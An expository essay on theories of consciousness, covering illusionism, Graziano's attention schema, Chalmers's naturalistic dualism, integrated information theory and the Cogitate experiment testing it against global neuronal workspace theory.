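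The neuroscientist Michael Graziano makes a similar point in *Illusionism Big and Small* (2024). He notes that a brain has a complicated pattern of blood flow, yet nobody can introspect it, because the neurons involved in thought and speech receive no information about it. So having something in one's brain is not enough for knowing or saying that one has it. If neurons produce a feeling as something extra, that feeling must alter the firing of other neurons before the person can mention it, and no known receptor responds to feelings. This is a serious difficulty for the view that a feeling is a separate product of the brain, but not for the view that a feeling is itself neural activity, since neurons respond to one another.

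### Graziano's attention schema

The debunking argument needs an explanation of why people believe in experience, and Graziano has proposed one of the most detailed. Graziano and Webb (2015), in *The attention schema theory*, start from the idea that attention is a competition among signals. When someone attends to an apple, the signals representing it suppress those for other things and gain more influence over memory and action. Attention alone lets the person process the apple's shape and colour, but it gives them no reason to say that they are aware of it.

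Graziano and Webb think the brain also keeps a simplified model of its own attention, because a model makes a complicated system easier to control. The brain similarly keeps track of how the limbs are arranged, and if it has the wrong position for an arm, the hand misses what it reaches for. The model of attention, which they call the attention schema, leaves out neurons and competing signals because the brain doesn't need those details. It represents only what attention does, which is to take hold of something and make it possible to act on it.

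The brain represents the whole situation by combining information about the apple, the person, and the attention that links them. The information about the apple lets the person report that it is red, and the information about the person lets them report that they have arms and legs. The attention schema leads them to also report an invisible hold on the apple, vaguely inside the head and without physical workings, which they call awareness. Graziano and Webb conclude that there is no mystery about how the brain produces this immaterial thing, because the person's description is just an incomplete account of attention.

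If awareness is a model that helps to control attention, as the theory claims, people should be able to attend to things they are not aware of, but with less control. Graziano and Webb cite a large body of evidence that attention and awareness can occur separately, and at least some studies in which attention without awareness was harder to control. These findings support a connection between awareness and the control of attention, but they do not show that awareness is only the content of a model. Someone who believes that experience has special qualities could also say that it helps people control their attention.

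It is also unclear why this model should leave people puzzled. Chalmers points out that people represent their own beliefs too. Someone can know they believe Canberra is in Australia without finding it mysterious that a brain could have that belief. Graziano and Webb can say that the attention schema represents something powerful with no tangible features, but beliefs have no tangible features either. So the theory may explain why people say they are aware of an apple without fully explaining why they think there is a hard problem.

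Graziano now prefers to call consciousness a caricature, because "illusion" suggests that nothing is there. In his theory, attention is real, but people describe it inaccurately. Chalmers counts him among those who have moved away from the strong illusionism that Frankish defends.

### Whether an illusion of experience is itself an experience

Many people first object that illusionism contradicts itself. A stick in water can look bent without being bent, but if someone feels as if they are in pain, that feeling is already an experience. Searle argued that where consciousness is concerned, the existence of the appearance is the reality.

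Frankish replies that "seeming" has two meanings. If it means having an experience with a certain feel, the objection is correct but assumes what illusionists deny. Illusionists use it to mean that people represent themselves as having such an experience, and that representation can be false. Chalmers, who agrees that the position is coherent, gives the example of people who think they see their whole field of view in sharp detail. They are wrong, and their mistake may be just a false judgement, without any detailed experience. Illusionists extend this to all experience. They still have to explain how a mere judgement could be as vivid as toothache, which Frankish acknowledges is a major challenge.

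Chalmers objects that illusionism is coherent but obviously false. He argues that people sometimes feel pain, and that strong illusionism must be false because it implies that nobody does. Illusionists will want to reply that people do feel pain, in the sense of being in a state that makes them wince and want relief. Chalmers answers that this isn't the sense in which people obviously feel pain. He thinks consistent illusionists should admit that they are denying something that seems undeniable.

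Chalmers treats pain as a fact that a theory must explain, not as a hypothesis. Frankish responds that people's reports about their own minds are open to correction, like any other observation. To rule out error, people would need the direct acquaintance with experience that Chalmers believes in. Even then, their thoughts and reports could be wrong, because they must represent an experience to think or talk about it, and they could misrepresent it. This argument casts doubt on the claim that introspection is infallible, but it gives much less reason to think that introspection is wrong about something as basic as whether pain hurts.

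*Illusionism, Moore, and Chalmers* (Loginov, 2024) discusses another reply, from the philosopher François Kammerer, that common sense may be enough to refute a purely philosophical doctrine but cannot refute science. For example, the Sun looks about as big as the Moon, but nobody uses this against astronomers. Loginov objects that illusionists cannot yet compare themselves to Galileo and Einstein, who made specific predictions that others later confirmed. This objection seems right as things stand. Even so, Loginov thinks Chalmers's argument fails, because he doubts that phenomenal consciousness, as philosophers understand it, is part of common sense.

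### What ordinary people think

Whether people outside philosophy believe in a hard problem is partly an empirical question. In a 2010 study, Sytsma and Machery asked philosophers and non-philosophers whether a robot could see red or feel pain. Most philosophers said it could do neither. Non-philosophers tended to say it could see red but not feel pain, which suggests that they do not group the two as experiences. Chalmers thinks they may have understood "see red" to mean only detecting the colour.

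Gottlieb and Lombrozo (2018) asked people whether science would one day fully explain various phenomena. The more closely a phenomenon involved subjective experience, the less confident people were. But according to a later analysis by Sytsma and Ozdemir, average answers were still on the optimistic side for the vast majority of items.

In *Do people think consciousness poses a hard problem?*, Díaz tested the central intuitions more directly in four online studies. In the first, 58 people read that every pain involves activity in a particular brain region and that the location of the activity determines whether the pain throbs or stabs. They also read a similar passage about water and H₂O. Most agreed that the brain activity fully explains the properties of pain (81%) and that the feeling of pain is just that activity (79%). Their average agreement was about the same for water. The second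 study varied how much scientific information its 64 participants received. Agreement about pain was similar to that in the first study, although agreement was higher for water than for pain.

Díaz then made the hard problem more noticeable. Sixty people read that pain is subjective, that brain activity is objective, and that their relationship has been controversial for centuries. Agreement fell to 47% on explanation and 57% on identity. When those who rejected the identity gave reasons, about half said something like "pain is more than just neural activity", and a similar number said that brain science was not advanced enough. The people classifying these answers often disagreed, so these proportions are rough.

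In the fourth study, researchers asked 119 people several questions and combined each person's answers into one score. By this score, 41% leaned towards believing in a gap between pain and brain activity, 48% leaned against it and 11% were exactly in the middle. People who thought the science was good or complete were less likely to believe in a gap. How reflective people were and how much attention they paid to their feelings made no significant difference.

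Díaz concludes that the intuitions are not widespread, that they come from doubts about the science, and that this suggests there is no hard problem. The last conclusion goes too far, since most people can fail to notice a real problem. The claim about doubts is uncertain, because believing that pain is more than brain activity might itself lead someone to doubt research that seems to equate the two. The studies were small and concerned only pain. Still, they make it hard to maintain that nearly everyone, when asked, judges that experience is more than brain activity. Professional philosophers are also divided, with 56% accepting physicalism about the mind and 27% rejecting it in a survey published in 2014.

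These results are awkward for illusionists as well as for Chalmers. Frankish suggests that evolution may have built the illusion into human psychology, in which case almost everyone should have it. Mandik (2016), in *Meta-Illusionism and Qualia Quietism*, doubts that people in general have any such illusion, and suggests that illusionists may be under an illusion in thinking they do. The surveys cannot settle this, because Díaz asked only whether people believe that pain is activity in the brain. A person might accept that on the word of neuroscientists and still believe that pain has a simple, private feel.

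## The view that experience must be treated as a basic feature of nature

Chalmers proposes that science add experience to the few things it takes as given and look for laws that connect it to physical processes, whereas illusionists argue that science doesn't have to explain the special qualities of experience. He compares his proposal to a change in nineteenth-century physics. Physicists found that they could not explain electromagnetism in terms of mechanical processes, so James Clerk Maxwell and others accepted electric charge and electromagnetic forces as basic and looked for the laws that govern them.

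Such laws would specify which physical systems have experiences and what those experiences are like, without changing the laws of physics. They would not explain why there is any experience at all, but Chalmers pointed out that physics does not explain why there is any matter either, and nobody counts this against physicists. He called his position naturalistic dualism because it treats experience as non-physical but governed by natural laws.

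Chalmers expected researchers to use thought experiments, their own experience and other people's reports as evidence, and then to choose the simplest theory that fits. He admitted that any such theory would remain more speculative than theories in other sciences.

### Replacing neurons with silicon

Chalmers proposed a principle of structural coherence, which holds that the structure of experience matches the structure of the information that guides behaviour. He also proposed a principle of organizational invariance, which holds that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organization have the same kind of experience. If this principle is true, a brain would have the same experiences after engineers replaced every neuron with a silicon chip that responded to its inputs exactly as the neuron did.

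Chalmers defended the principle with a thought experiment about what he called dancing qualia:

1. Suppose the principle is false, and that a person sees red where their silicon duplicate sees blue.
2. Engineers could turn one into the other by replacing a few neurons at a time. Somewhere in the series there must be two systems that have different experiences although less than a tenth of the brain differs between them.
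3. Take the first of these systems and install the second one's silicon circuit as a backup, next to the neurons it would replace. Add a switch between the two.
4. Flipping the switch changes the person's experience from red to blue, and flipping it back restores the red.
5. The two circuits affect the rest of the brain in the same way, so the person's thoughts and behaviour stay the same. They cannot even think that something strange has just happened.
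6. It is very implausible that such a large change could escape someone who was paying attention, so the supposition in the first step is probably false.

This argument concerns a duplicate whose experiences differ from the original's, but *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) also covers a duplicate that has none. If experience faded gradually as chips replaced neurons, someone halfway through might insist that they saw bright red while experiencing only a faint pink. Chalmers thought it implausible that a rational person could be so wrong about their own experience.

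Neither argument conflicts with his view that zombies are conceivable, because he thought that a silicon duplicate without experience was logically possible but that the laws of nature ruled it out.

The weak point is the sixth step. In *Let's Dance!*, Van Heuveln, Dietrich and Oshima accuse Chalmers of equivocation, and "noticing" a change can indeed mean two things. If it means forming the thought that something has changed, the person cannot notice, because the setup guarantees that their thoughts stay the same. If it means having an experience that changes, the person does notice but cannot report it.

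The fading case has a similar weakness. Someone who doubts that silicon can support experience has no reason to trust what a half-silicon person says about seeing red. Still, the two arguments show that anyone who rejects the principle has to accept that people could be badly wrong about their present experience without any fault in their reasoning.

### Information with two aspects

Chalmers considered these principles too high-level to be basic laws. He proposed, as a candidate for a basic law, that information has two aspects, one physical and one experiential. He used "information" roughly as the mathematician Claude Shannon did, for a set of possible states and the differences between them. A system physically carries information when differences between its states lead to different effects. The signals that distinguish colours in the visual system carry information in this sense, and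 the experiences of those colours differ from one another in a corresponding way. Chalmers suggested that the signals and the experiences are two aspects of the same information.

He called this more an idea than a theory. It does not specify whether all information has an experiential aspect. If only some does, the proposal needs a further condition to determine which. If all of it does, even a thermostat might have extremely simple experience. Chalmers thought this less absurd than it sounds, because basic properties such as mass are usually widespread, but he left the question open. The proposal also does not specify what experience should accompany a given piece of information.

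### Whether experience would do anything

The comparison with electric charge fails in one important respect, because physicists accepted charge for its effect on how things move. If physical causes are enough to explain everything the body does, non-physical experience seems to have no effect on behavior. Nerve signals would make someone pull their hand away from a flame, and the pain would accompany those signals without causing the movement. Philosophers call this view epiphenomenalism.

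This view makes it hard to explain how people can talk about their experiences. It also makes it hard to explain why harmful things generally hurt and beneficial things generally feel pleasant, a pattern the psychologist William James observed in 1890. Natural selection could explain the pattern if feelings influence behaviour. If feelings have no influence, animals would have survived just as well had burns felt delightful. A dualist can say that experiences act on the brain, but then physics is incomplete, and neuroscientists have not found neurons firing in ways that physical causes cannot explain.

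Chalmers suggested a way out based on an idea that goes back to the philosopher Bertrand Russell: physics describes only what matter does. Similarly, the rules of chess specify how a bishop moves but not what it is made of. If matter also has an inner nature, that nature might be experience, or something simpler that gives rise to experience. Pain would then be part of what causes physical events. This view is called Russellian monism, and the version in which experience itself is basic and widespread is a form of panpsychism.

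This view gives experience a causal role, but it is less clear that the way pain feels affects what people do. If the inner natures of pain and pleasure had been swapped while the physical laws stayed the same, people would still pull their hands away from flames. A critic can also deny that matter has any inner nature beyond what it does.

The view also faces what philosophers call the combination problem. If electrons have tiny experiences, panpsychists have to explain how billions of those experiences make up one person's experience of a face. James imagined giving each of twelve men one word of a sentence. However closely the men stand together and however hard each thinks of his word, nobody is conscious of the whole sentence. It seems just as conceivable that every particle in a brain could have its own experience without any larger experience existing. Panpsychism would then replace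 the explanatory gap between matter and experience with one between the particles' experiences and the person's.

A panpsychist could propose a law by which small experiences produce a large one. But the large experience would then exist in addition to the small ones, and the panpsychist would again have to explain what it does.

### IIT's starting point

Integrated information theory (IIT) also starts from experience but makes much more detailed claims about the physical side. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced it in *An information integration theory of consciousness* (2004), which drew on the ideas that each experience is one of a vast number a person could have had and that each is a unified whole. The current version appears in *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2022).

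The first claim of integrated information theory is that experience exists. Albantakis and colleagues consider this impossible to doubt because doubting is itself an experience. Illusionists, who treat doubting as just a kind of judgement, would disagree. Albantakis and colleagues then list five properties that they think every conceivable experience must have, and call them axioms. They pair each axiom with a postulate, which states the requirement it places on the physical basis of experience. They define physical existence as the power to affect things and be affected by them.

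| Property | Axiom: every experience | Postulate: its physical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | exists | must have causes and effects |
| Intrinsicality | exists for itself | must have causes and effects within itself |
| Information | is this specific one | must pick out a specific cause and a specific effect |
| Integration | is a whole that does not reduce to separate experiences | must do so as a whole that does not reduce to separate parts |
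| Exclusion | is definite, with neither more nor less in it | must consist of a definite set of units |
| Composition | has a structure | must contain parts with causes and effects of their own, which can overlap |

For example, someone who wakes up and sees their bedroom experiences the left and right sides together. The view does not include the wall behind their head, and it has a structure, with a body lying on a bed in a room. The list leaves out time, emotion and the sense of self because people can conceive of experiences without them, and sometimes have such experiences in dreams, in meditation or on drugs.

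### Cutting a system to see what is lost

Researchers using IIT test whether a system is integrated by comparing it with the same system after a cut. In a simplified example, two units, A and B, are each on or off, and at every step each unit copies the other. If A is on and B is off, A will be off and B will be on at the next step. Knowing the pair's present state narrows its next state from four possibilities to one, which is 2 bits of information.

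If both connections are cut and each unit receives random signals instead, A's present state gives no information about A's next state, which used to depend on B. The same is true of B, so the separated units carry 0 bits. Cutting only one connection would lose 1 bit. Every possible cut loses information, so the pair is integrated.

Suppose instead that B copies A, but A switches on and off at random. Cutting the connection from A to B loses 1 bit. But IIT also allows a one-way cut that blocks only B's influence on A, and this loses nothing because B has no influence on A. IIT measures integration by the cut that makes the least difference, so the pair's integration is zero. This reflects IIT's requirement that a unit in a system can both affect the rest of the system and be affected by it. Any network in which signals travel only forward therefore has zero integration and, according to IIT,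 cannot be conscious as a whole.

The official measure, φ, builds on a quantity called intrinsic information. For a system's effects, this is p × log₂(p/q), where p is the probability of a particular next state given the present one and q is that state's average probability across all possible present states. When the copying is perfect, p is 1 and q is 1/4, which gives 2. If each unit copies correctly only 90% of the time, p falls to 0.81 and the result is about 1.37. To calculate φ, researchers replace q with the probability that remains after a cut. They do the same for the system's causes and keep the smaller result. When choosing which cut to use, they also adjust for the number of connections each cut affects.

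Many overlapping groups of units can have some integration, but by the exclusion postulate only the group with the highest φ has an experience. In one of Albantakis and colleagues' examples, a network of three units has a φ of 0.13, while two of its units on their own have a φ of 0.17, so by this postulate the pair is conscious and the whole network is not.

This rule avoids the combination problem, because small experiences never have to merge. If a whole brain area has a higher φ than any group of neurons that overlaps with it, the area has an experience and the smaller groups within it have none. A drawback is that whether a group of neurons is conscious can depend on what surrounds it. The philosopher Hedda Hassel Mørch argued that this conflicts with the axiom that experience exists for itself. One reply is that the axiom makes experience independent only of an outside observer's point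 of view, not of surrounding matter.

### Identifying an experience with a causal structure

Once researchers have found the group with the highest φ, they work out the causes and effects of each subset of its units, and how these overlap. The result is the group's cause-effect structure. IIT's central claim is that an experience is identical to this structure, so that every feature of the experience corresponds to a feature of the structure. The sum of the integrated information of the structure's components is Φ, or "big phi", which measures how much consciousness there is.

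Φ depends heavily on how the units are connected. Albantakis and colleagues compared two simulated networks of six units each. In one, the units formed a ring in which each copied the one before it, and Φ was 7.65. In the other, the connections were more varied, and Φ was 6,747. The second network's structure had 24 basic components and more than 600,000 overlaps among them.

A silent unit can contribute to an experience as long as it could have fired. In another simulation, with five units, permanently disabling one of them cut Φ from 10.79 to 3.31, while switching it off but leaving it able to fire raised Φ slightly. IIT therefore implies that a brain could be conscious with hardly any of its neurons active, as long as the inactive ones could still fire.

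In their later overview, Tononi and Boly hold that only conscious entities exist in their own right, while tables and planets exist only for something else. They add that only what exists can cause anything, so people, rather than their neurons, cause their actions. This would give experience a large causal role, but it is hard to reconcile with the theory's method, which derives the cause-effect structure from what the units do to one another.

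It is doubtful that the identity answers the hard problem, because someone can accept every calculation and still ask why a structure of causes and effects should feel like anything. IIT's supporters reply that they began with experience and looked for its physical counterpart, so they never had to derive experience from matter. This explains their method, but the identity remains a hypothesis, which Chalmers could treat as a candidate for one of his basic laws.

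IIT rejects Chalmers's principle of organizational invariance. Albantakis and colleagues describe three small devices that each count eight coins and then open a gate. All three go through matching sequences of overall states, but their units interact differently. The first has a Φ of 21.01 and the second 3.64, while the third is not integrated and splits into two smaller systems. The example does not refute Chalmers's principle, which applies only when the organization matches in fine detail.

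Chalmers and IIT's supporters disagree more sharply over computers. *The Problem with Phi* reports Tononi and Koch's claim that an electronic device with connections and activity like the brain's would be conscious, while an ordinary digital computer simulating the same brain would not. Chalmers holds that a simulation detailed enough to reproduce the brain's organization would have the brain's experiences. Under IIT, a computer's consciousness depends on how its physical parts act on one another, whatever program it is running. IIT's supporters therefore have to accept that a replacement part could change someone's experience without changing anything the person thinks or says, which Chalmers found implausible. Critics have developed this point into the unfolding argument, with which they question whether anyone could test IIT.

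### Objections to the axioms and the mathematics

Exclusion is not obvious, although IIT's axioms are supposed to be beyond doubt. In *Integrated information theory: the good, the bad and the misunderstood*, Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues (2026) consider it a reasonable assumption but deny that introspection reveals it. Tononi and Boly argue that anyone who imagines an experience with more or less in it is imagining a different definite experience. This shows that each experience contains exactly what it contains, but it doesn't rule out a second, slightly smaller experience in the same brain at the same time, which IIT needs exclusion to do.

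The step from axioms to postulates is also open to question. Albantakis and colleagues call it an inference to a good explanation, so someone could accept all the axioms and still translate them into physical terms differently. Barrett and colleagues point out that supporters would still have to prove that no other mathematical procedure fits the axioms.

A more immediate problem is that nobody can calculate φ or Φ for a brain. There are far too many possible cuts, and Barrett and colleagues argue that the quantities are not even well defined for brains. The formulas require the probability of the next state given only the present one. In most standard models of the brain, the next state also depends on earlier states, so there is no single probability to use. IIT requires researchers to consider every way of dividing a system into units and time steps, and the problem arises if even one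 division depends on earlier states in this way. The formulas also cannot handle quantities that vary continuously without fixed limits, such as the voltage across a neuron's membrane.

Researchers have calculated the theory's own measures only for small artificial networks. In brains they use simpler measures inspired by the theory, which some call approximations to Φ. Barrett and colleagues object that nobody can approximate a quantity that has no defined value. They compare the simpler measures to gross domestic product, which indicates something about a country's standard of living but isn't an estimate of it. When researchers tried several of these measures on simple models, they often moved in opposite directions. This is a serious problem for a theory whose main attraction is its precision, although a later version might solve it.

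The computer scientist Scott Aaronson raised a different objection in 2014. IIT implies that a large grid of simple logic gates, each connected to its neighbours, can have an arbitrarily high Φ even when every gate is inactive. If Φ measures the amount of consciousness, a big enough inactive grid would be more conscious than any person.

Barrett and colleagues reply that a high Φ need not mean a rich mental life. On their reading of IIT, an inactive grid would have at most one unchanging experience, something like empty space. They suggest describing consciousness along several dimensions, including how much its contents vary over time and how complex they are. Their proposal makes the result less absurd, but it gives up IIT's official claim that Φ measures the quantity of consciousness. The grid would still be conscious, and many people will take that as evidence that the theory is wrong.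 Supporters can answer that intuitions about grids are a poor guide, since nobody has an independent way to tell what has experiences.

IIT also implies a form of panpsychism in which every piece of matter belongs to exactly one conscious system at any moment. Most of these systems are tiny and have almost no content. Tononi and Boly call them "ontological dust" and deny that they are conscious in any meaningful sense. Barrett and colleagues do not consider this a special problem for IIT, because every proposed explanation of consciousness has some implausible consequence.

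### The pseudoscience dispute

In June 2023, researchers announced the first results of an experiment designed to test IIT against global neuronal workspace theory. Bayne (2023) describes the results as inconclusive, since some favoured one theory and some the other, but they received wide press coverage. That September, researchers including Hakwan Lau posted an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. According to The New York Times (2025), the critics argued that the experiment had not tested the fundamental parts of IIT. They also pointed out that IIT might imply that even plants are slightly conscious, and said they had a duty to protect the public from "scientific misinformation".

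The letter drew objections from people who do not accept IIT. *Ambitious theories of consciousness are not "scientific misinformation"* is by a former doctoral student of Tononi's who had published papers on the theory's problems and just devoted several chapters of a book to its failures. He defended it anyway, because he did not think a panel of experts should settle such debates by declaring ideas misinformation. IIT was also not a fringe theory, as Nautilus reports that nearly half of respondents to a survey at the field's main annual conference called it definitely or probably promising.

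The critics published a fuller case in *Nature Neuroscience* in March 2025. Tononi and his colleagues replied that the original letter "had much fervor and little fact". In *Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*, they argued that the attack revealed a crisis in the dominant view that consciousness is a matter of computation and function. In *A science of consciousness beyond pseudo-science and pseudo-consciousness*, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) assessed the charge and tried to draw constructive lessons from the dispute.

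The critics were right that experiments have not tested IIT's central identity. Barrett and colleagues distinguish strong IIT, which includes that identity, from weak IIT, which looks only for measurable features of brain activity that help explain features of experience. They think the evidence so far fits both versions, and arguably the workspace theory too. But experiments have not established the identities that Dehaene and Lamme propose either, so this is a poor reason to single out IIT as pseudoscience.

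Tononi and his colleagues' diagnosis is also unconvincing, because people can doubt IIT without believing that consciousness is computation. Barrett and colleagues, for example, admire the decision to start from experience and object mainly to the mathematics.

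## What experiments have found about where and when experience arises in the brain

The experiment that set off the pseudoscience dispute was part of a much longer effort to find where in the brain experience arises. Researchers have ruled out some possibilities, but they still disagree about the role of the front of the brain.

### What researchers agree on

In humans and other mammals, consciousness depends heavily on the thalamocortical system, which is made up of the cortex and the thalamus, a structure deep in the brain that relays signals to the cortex. *Consciousness science* lists this among the well-established facts, and adds that the cerebellum, which lies below the back of the cortex, is not strongly involved. The cerebellum contains many more neurons than the thalamocortical system, but people with severe damage to it remain conscious, though they move clumsily. So the number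 of neurons in a structure can't be what matters for consciousness.

This finding does not favour either IIT or GNWT, the two theories that researchers have tested most. IIT's supporters point out that the cerebellum's circuits work largely in parallel and have little effect on one another, which would make its integration low. GNWT's supporters can say that the cerebellum is not part of the network that broadcasts information.

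Researchers also agree that different regions of the cortex are associated with different contents of experience, such as sights, sounds and emotions. They disagree about whether seeing a face requires only the visual areas at the back of the cortex or the prefrontal cortex as well. According to GNWT and some higher-order theories, the prefrontal cortex is essential. Supporters of recurrent processing theory and IIT think the back of the cortex is enough.

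*An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023) explains why GNWT and IIT differ on where experience arises. For GNWT, prefrontal and parietal neurons have the long, two-way connections that a workspace would need to share information. IIT's supporters expect φ to be highest where neurons form densely connected grids, as they do in a "hot zone" covering the parietal, occipital and lateral temporal regions. But IIT's axioms mention no part of the brain, and the protocol calls the theory's prediction about location auxiliary.

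Earlier experiments could not settle the matter, partly because most required people to report what they saw. Svet and Perera Molligoda Arachchige (2026), in *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, cite work on binocular rivalry in which frontal activity correlated with introspecting and reporting, not with which picture the person saw. They add that failing to find frontal activity does not refute the prefrontal theories.

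There may also be no single answer. In *Towards a pluralistic neurobiological understanding of consciousness*, the neuroscientist Biyu He points to evidence that the regions involved in conscious vision, the timing of their activity and the direction of information flow all vary with circumstances. If so, searching for one generic correlate may not be fruitful, and each side could be right about some cases.

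In 1998, Koch bet Chalmers that scientists would discover the neural correlates of consciousness within 25 years. He conceded in June 2023, at a conference in New York. The bet was only about correlates, although Nautilus' *The Search for Where Consciousness Lives in the Brain* (2026) describes Koch as having been certain that a solution to the hard problem was close. His loss shows that finding the correlates, which Chalmers considered open to ordinary research, was harder than Koch expected. It doesn't show that nobody can explain why any brain activity comes with experience, since Koch could have won without explaining this.

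### Why so few experiments count against a theory

Progress has been slow partly because of how researchers have tested their theories. In 2022, Yaron, Melloni, Pitts and Mudrik published ConTraSt, a database they built to compare experiments on theories of consciousness. *Consciousness science* reports that only 15% of the experiments they reviewed challenged a theory. Researchers had designed 35% to test a theory's predictions, and only 7% tested more than one theory.

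These theories contradict one another, so they cannot all deserve such consistent support. Many researchers probably interpreted their results after the fact in terms of a theory they already favoured. The review of the database also found that whether an experiment supported a theory often depended on the researchers' choice of methods.

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories have to agree on the methods and on what would count as failure before anyone collects data. The Templeton World Charity Foundation set up five of these collaborations on consciousness. The first, called Cogitate, compared GNWT with IIT. Its planners included Dehaene, who supports GNWT, and Tononi and Koch, who support IIT.

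### How Cogitate worked

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports on 256 people who looked at pictures while researchers recorded their brain activity, using fMRI for 120, MEG for 102, and electrodes inside the skull for 34 epilepsy patients. Teams with no stake in either theory collected and analysed the data. For fMRI and MEG, they refined their analysis on a third of the data and used the rest for the test.

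Each picture showed a face, an object, a letter or a meaningless letter-like shape. It faced left, right or forwards and stayed on the screen for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds. In each block of trials, people looked out for two particular targets, such as one face and one object. Other faces and objects were then relevant to the task, while letters and letter-like shapes were irrelevant. In other blocks, this was reversed. The researchers could therefore check whether a pattern of brain activity appeared even when people didn't need to do anything about a picture they saw.

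The rival camps agreed on three sets of predictions:

| Question | GNWT | IIT |
|---|---|---|
| Where does brain activity reveal what a person sees? | In the prefrontal cortex, among other areas | Most clearly in the posterior cortex, with no improvement from adding prefrontal activity |
| What happens while the picture stays on the screen? | The prefrontal cortex ignites briefly after the picture appears and again after it disappears | Activity in the posterior cortex lasts as long as the experience |
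| Which areas synchronise? | The prefrontal cortex and areas specialised for faces or objects, briefly | Those specialised areas and early visual areas, for as long as the experience lasts |

In Dehaene's account, the workspace becomes active when the brain has to update its picture of the world. While nothing changes, the brain can store the current picture without continuous firing, through temporary changes in the connections between neurons. A face vanishing from the screen requires an update, so it should cause a second ignition.

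### What the recordings revealed about the pictures

To find out where the brain carried information about the pictures, the researchers trained a program to tell from brain activity whether a person was looking at a face or an object. They trained it on trials where the pictures were irrelevant to the task and tested it on trials where they were relevant, so its accuracy could not come from task-related activity alone.

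The program was right more than 95% of the time with recordings from electrodes in the posterior cortex, for roughly as long as the picture was visible. With prefrontal recordings, it was right about 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and only for about 0.2 to 0.4 seconds. The fMRI results were similar, at about 75% for posterior areas and 60% for parts of the prefrontal cortex, and both theories passed this part of the test.

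Researchers could tell which way a face was pointing from posterior electrodes about 95% of the time, after combining trials to reduce noise, but they could not tell from prefrontal electrodes. Depending on the analysis, the prefrontal data were about five to nine times more likely if there was no such information there than if there was. With MEG, accuracy for the prefrontal cortex was 35%, barely above the 33% expected from guessing, and that small difference may have come from signals leaking in from the back of the brain. The researchers also found no prefrontal information about which particular face or object a person was seeing.

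This is a problem for GNWT because people could plainly see which way the faces were pointing. If the workspace broadcasts everything a person is conscious of, this information should have been in the prefrontal cortex. The electrodes may have been too coarse to detect it, since Bellet and colleagues did find detailed information when they recorded individual prefrontal neurons in monkeys. But recordings from the same kind of coarse electrode easily distinguished faces from objects in the prefrontal cortex. The workspace may therefore carry broad categories while other areas carry the details, in which case GNWT's supporters would have to change their account of what it broadcasts.

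Adding prefrontal recordings to posterior ones did not improve the program's performance, as IIT's supporters had predicted. But this does little to favor IIT over GNWT, because GNWT's supporters expected the same result. They think the prefrontal cortex passes on information that other areas already have.

### How long the activity lasted

Of 657 electrodes in the posterior cortex, 25 recorded activity that lasted longer when the picture was shown for longer. Twelve of these did so for every kind of picture and were mostly in early visual areas. The other 13 responded to particular categories, usually faces. This was enough for IIT to pass by the agreed criteria, but few electrodes showed the effect. Among 53 electrodes that responded selectively to faces, only eight showed the sustained activity the theory predicts, while most of the rest responded briefly when the face appeared.

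In the prefrontal cortex, 123 of 655 electrodes responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pattern of responding once when it appeared and again when it disappeared. The analysis could detect this pattern, as it did at ten electrodes in visual areas. A looser search found one prefrontal electrode that responded at both times, but earlier than predicted.

The researchers also examined how long information about a picture lasted. In the posterior cortex, information about whether the picture showed a face or an object, and about which object it showed, persisted. Information about which way a face was pointing faded after half a second. If an experience is identical to a structure in the posterior cortex, as IIT claims, the part corresponding to the face's direction should have lasted as long as people saw the face pointing that way. The MEG recordings supported neither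 theory's prediction about duration.

### Whether the areas synchronised

Neither theory's prediction about synchrony held up on the measure the two sides had agreed on. The areas specialised for faces and objects synchronised with early visual areas, but only briefly and at lower frequencies than IIT's supporters expected. The picture's appearance explained most of this synchrony, because a sudden stimulus makes many areas respond at once.

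A second measure, which the researchers added as an exploratory analysis, gave results more favorable to GNWT. It compared rises and falls in the strength of activity instead of its rhythm, after removing the direct response to the picture. The electrode recordings showed connections between the prefrontal cortex and both the face and object areas at about the predicted time. The connections IIT's supporters had predicted were again too brief.

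Ferrante and colleagues consider the lack of sustained synchrony the most direct challenge to IIT. However, the evidence is limited because only 12 electrodes were in the two earliest visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex. MEG and fMRI covered the early visual areas better, but neither measures both location and timing precisely. The result is a good reason to doubt IIT's prediction of sustained synchrony, but probably not enough to reject it.

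### How the two camps read the results

The neutral researchers declined to name a winner. They considered the missing response when pictures disappeared the most serious problem for GNWT, followed by the missing prefrontal information. Supporters of both theories, including Koch, Tononi and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop GNWT, later contributed to Gibbons, McBride and colleagues (2026), *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, which describes a follow-up experiment on animals. The paper describes the earlier results on location and duration as favouring IIT overall, and those on connections between areas as partly favouring GNWT.

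They also write that GNWT did not directly predict a second ignition, the one missing from the results, because the theory implies that a picture's disappearance causes an ignition only if the person is aware of it. The 2023 protocol also contains this condition, so GNWT's supporters did not invent it afterwards. But people were watching a clearly visible picture give way to a blank screen. They may not have cared exactly when it vanished, but it is hard to believe they were unaware of it on trial after trial.

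GNWT's other prediction about timing changed more. In the 2023 protocol, which Dehaene co-wrote, the workspace does not need to stay active while a person keeps seeing the same thing. In the 2026 protocol, it actively maintains the information for as long as the person is conscious of it. Cogitate's results do not fit this version any better, because prefrontal information about the irrelevant pictures lasted only a fraction of a second. Having two versions also makes it harder to say which result would count against GNWT.

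In a February 2026 lecture, *La “distillation” des corrélats neuronaux de la perception consciente*, Dehaene still presented ignition as a key prediction of GNWT. Seth had already written in Nautilus' *Inside the Big Bet on Consciousness* (2025) that he thought a theory's main supporters were very unlikely to change their minds, whatever the outcome. He cited the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who advised the project and thought such collaborations could still be worthwhile because other people might change their minds.

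Seth also noted that Cogitate did not test the core claims of either theory, and Ferrante and colleagues say much the same. It is difficult to test directly whether an experience is a broadcast or a causal structure, so they tested where and when each camp expected the relevant activity to occur. IIT's supporters could keep their central idea by deciding that the structure is somewhere else, and GNWT's supporters could keep theirs by deciding that the workspace depends less on the prefrontal cortex.

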